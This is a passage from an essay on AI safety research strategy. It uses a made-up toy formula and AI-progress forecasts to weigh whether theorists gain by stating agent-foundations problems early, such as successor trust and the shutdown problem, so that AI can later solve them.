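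The same neglect makes a problem more likely to be badly stated, since people usually find loopholes by working on the problem. If AI solvers turn to agent foundations soon, many of their first successes may therefore resemble the solution to problem 124, a quick and valid answer to a question that somebody then has to restate.

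## When early formulation pays off

Each objection would reduce the value of early formulation in a different way, and a small formula lets us compare them. The formula doesn't come from any of the works discussed so far, and its inputs are made up. It can show which assumptions matter most, but not how valuable the strategy is.

Suppose a theorist states a problem now. The gain is

s × f × a × [G(t) − G(t + d)]

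where

- s is the chance that people still want this statement when AI can solve it
- f is the chance that the statement is faithful
- a is the chance that AI then solves it
- t is the number of months until the answer arrives
- d is the extra delay if nobody had prepared the statement
- G(t) is the chance that people can still use an answer that arrives in month t

The difference in brackets is the chance that a good answer arrives in time only because somebody started early.

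Let s = 0.4, f = 0.5, a = 0.5 and t = 18, and let G(t) = e^(−t/24), so people have on average 24 months left to use an answer. G(18) is about 0.47. If stating the problem later would have delayed the answer by six months, it would have arrived in month 24, when G is about 0.37. The difference is about 0.10, and multiplying it by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives a gain of about 0.010. A theorist would have to state about a hundred problems like this to expect one more answer in time. With a delay of one month the gain is 0.002, and with a delay of 24 months it is 0.030.

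### Which objection changes which input

The table starts from the six-month case and changes one input at a time.

| If this is true | Change | New gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most early statements turn out wrong or obsolete | s falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.003 |
| AI can restate the problem in a month | d falls from 6 to 1 | 0.002 |
| AI finds the answer just as fast without a statement | d falls to 0 | 0 |
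| Precise versions usually lose the original question | f falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.002 |
| AI solves as few problems as in *FrontierMath Erdős* | a falls from 0.5 to 0.03 | 0.0006 |

Only one of these claims removes the gain completely, but several could be true together, and the reductions multiply. Raising both s and f from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the gain from 0.002 to 0.033, a factor of about sixteen. Changing d from one month to 24 makes a similar difference. A theorist can raise s and f by choosing questions that will matter whatever AI looks like and by testing her definitions, but she has little control over d.

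An AI that solves hard problems well is probably also good at stating them, so a and d are linked. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI solves 90% of the problems (a) and could have stated them in a month (d). In the other, it solves 10% and would have needed two years to state them. The average gain is about 0.005, but it would be 0.016 if the same values of a and d were unrelated. Anyone who estimates a and d separately will therefore probably overrate early formulation.

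### What the formula leaves out

This leaves out Dai's argument about legibility. If stating an unsolved problem clearly persuades company leaders to wait, then doing so helps even when *a* is zero.

The formula also leaves out the harm from a misleading formulation. With the original inputs, the chance that AI solves an unfaithful version that people still want is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1, which is ten times the gain in the six-month case. If people mistook one in ten of those solutions for the real answer, and each mistake did as much harm as a real answer does good, the harm would cancel the gain. This assumes that someone stating the problem later would have stated it faithfully, which is plausible if she knew more about the systems involved.

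Someone also has to spend computing power on the problem. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can direct future AI researchers, and that without one people would have to rely more on AI's own judgement of what to study. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI workers at a company will pursue only what its leaders, or an AI they defer to, respect, so theorists should work on their credibility. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that researchers outside the companies can run public models on whatever they like.

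Other commenters doubted that this would last. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling access to their best models. If progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind could be far weaker. The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts was unreleased, which supports these doubts. Resolution expects it may need strong security before companies share such models with it. An independent theorist with a good problem but no access to such models should use a lower value of a.

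### How soon AI might state the problems itself

In a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, sixteen months from November 2026. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. If it arrives on time and can set questions on a subject like trust between agents, d may be only a few weeks for a statement finished early in 2028, and people would get little benefit from that statement.

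The strongest evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about eleven weeks, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

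In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, used METR's figures to revise their forecasts. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. A company reaches that point roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

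Later evidence made these forecasts much earlier in less than three months. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029, and his model assigned less than 4% to the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report. Brendan Halstead gave an easier milestone, an AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers, a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, according to the August update from the AI Futures Project. A theorist shouldn't plan around one date when forecasters can change their minds so quickly. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that fail if progress is faster or slower than expected.

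The forecasts also concern AI research in general, and stating problems about trust or agency may take longer to automate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to "well-specified tasks" that a program or language model can grade, and not to messier ones. If so, AI will get better at solving precise problems sooner than at finding them. In the formula, t would fall while d stayed long, and early formulation is worth most under those conditions.

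The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. But OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them thought he was still better than AI at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last. The AI Futures Project also mentions a preliminary result in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste, but that test used tasks with checkable answers, and there is no such answer against which to check a new definition of trust.

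### If superintelligence comes soon

Gillen thinks his team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. In the formula, G(t) would then already be close to zero when the answer arrives. If people have an average of six months to use an answer instead of 24, the gain from getting it six months sooner falls from 0.010 to 0.003.

But the gain also shrinks if people have plenty of time. If they have ten years on average, the gain is only 0.004, because somebody could state the problem later and still get an answer in time. With these inputs, early formulation helps most when people have about 21 months, slightly longer than the answer takes.

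The next table combines different assumptions about AI and time. It keeps s × f × a at 0.1.

| Future | t | d | Average months left to use an answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns to solve and state problems almost together | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.003 |
| AI solves well but states problems badly, and time is short | 12 | 24 | 12 | 0.032 |
| The same AI, but people agree to slow development | 12 | 24 | 60 | 0.027 |
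| AI makes slow progress at both | 18 | 24 | 120 | 0.016 |

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each future by its probability and by how much one's work would matter in it. Suppose a theorist gives the first future a 50% chance and divides the rest equally among the other three. About 90% of her expected gain then comes from those three. So she can believe that AI will probably overtake her and still have good reason to formulate problems, unless something else would be a better use of her time.

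### Other ways to spend the year

Gillen considers work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research. One reason follows from the formula. A delay that gives people six more months to use answers is worth as much, for each unprepared problem, as a formulation that saves six months. If there are a hundred such problems, the delay is worth a hundred formulations. A theorist who can produce two formulations a year would do as much good by raising the chance of the delay by two percentage points in that time.

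That is a lot of delay for one person to cause, and a mathematician with no contacts in government or at AI companies probably can't do it. But the delay would also help the rest of AI safety, so a smaller chance of causing it could be enough. In an interview published by Reed, Geoffrey Irving says he thinks slowing development would require agreement from fewer than ten people. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The comparison assumes that a slowdown wouldn't also hold back the AI that solves the problems. Gillen is already good at theory and is continuing with it because he sees value in "continuing to chip away" at what alignment will need.

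Another option is to teach AI which questions are worth asking, as Resolution hopes to do with data on experienced researchers' choices. Anthropic has built TASTE, a benchmark of experienced safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. If work like this shortened d from six months to five for a hundred problems, it would be worth about fifteen formulations. So a small group of theorists could do more good by recording their judgements than by writing definitions.

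It is less clear that AI can learn what agent foundations needs from such data. TASTE concentrates on cases where researchers agree, because otherwise there would be no standard for scoring the AI, but researchers in agent foundations often disagree about which definitions are promising. Better taste would also help AI companies build more capable systems, which could leave less time to use any answer. Before joining Resolution, Gillen had a similar worry about its plans for automation, but he now expects it to avoid research that would improve AI's general capabilities.

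Theorists could also judge what AI produces. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix. In the comments on Nesov's post, Jurkovic expects a period when AI carries out research well but manages it badly, and companies want human experts to supervise many agents. Even if few machine-written problems matter, a theorist may find more good ones in ten weeks of sorting than she would write in a year.

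Having AI write the definitions and theorists review them is the most serious alternative to writing problems by hand, but the two kinds of work depend on each other. A theorist can recognise a bad definition of trust partly because she has tried to define it herself and seen how her attempt failed. Someone who has only reviewed an AI's definitions may not notice what they all leave out. A theorist could reasonably spend a few weeks on her own definition before looking at the AI's.

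The last option is to solve problems directly, with AI's help. If a theorist and an AI reach an answer in month 9 instead of month 18, the gain is about 0.021, twice the gain from saving six months through early formulation. AI can already solve some precisely stated problems, so she should give each statement to the best AI she can use on the day she finishes it, rather than store it for later. The $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed is small compared with her salary, and a surprisingly easy solution may expose a loophole in the statement. She should spend months on a proof herself only when AI has failed and she can't choose the next definition without the answer.

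Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, thinks short timelines make long-term theory perhaps ten times less useful. He would rather people studied existing systems or worked on governance. He also suspects theorists of looking for reasons to continue work they enjoy. The formula can't settle this, because it counts answers to theoretical questions without measuring how much safer an answer would make anyone. A theorist who thinks a definition of trust would hardly affect what companies build should work on something else, however large s, f and a are.

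### Which confusions to start with

A theorist can often gain more by choosing a question that would otherwise go unstated for a long time than one that she can state well and AI can certainly solve. Suppose one problem has s = 0.5, f = 0.9 and a = 0.9, but AI could have stated it in a month. With the original t and G, the gain is about 0.008. Another has s = 0.8, f = 0.3 and a = 0.3, and nobody would otherwise state it for two years. Although she will probably fail, the gain is about 0.021, nearly three times as much.

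Levine's question about the length of FairBot's proofs resembles the first problem, so there is little reason to spend months on it. Someone should settle the remaining details and give the question to a solver.

The question of when to trust a successor is a better place to begin. Companies are already using AI to help build the next generation, so people will need an answer whatever form AI takes. They will need it before they let AI choose its successors' design, and they have particular reason not to rely on an AI's own definition of when to trust AI. But theorists have only partial results, so f is low. The shutdown problem matters for similar reasons and has the advantage of a small, precise version with known faults.

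The immediate task with counterlogicals is to separate the uses people have in mind, because no single definition is likely to serve them all. A single finished definition would also be premature for the question of whether a capable system must be built like an agent. A theorist could first collect examples like the Nim programs and record what a useful answer would have to imply about each. That would improve f for whoever writes the definition, including an AI.

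Early work on a neglected question also tends to yield more than later work on one that is already well formulated. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gain, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only an eighth. So a theorist with a year might write a page on each of several confusions, noting the tempting definitions that fail, before choosing one to state fully. She should then spend most of her remaining time on the confusion that AI handles worst, and check whether it is still the worst whenever a better model appears.
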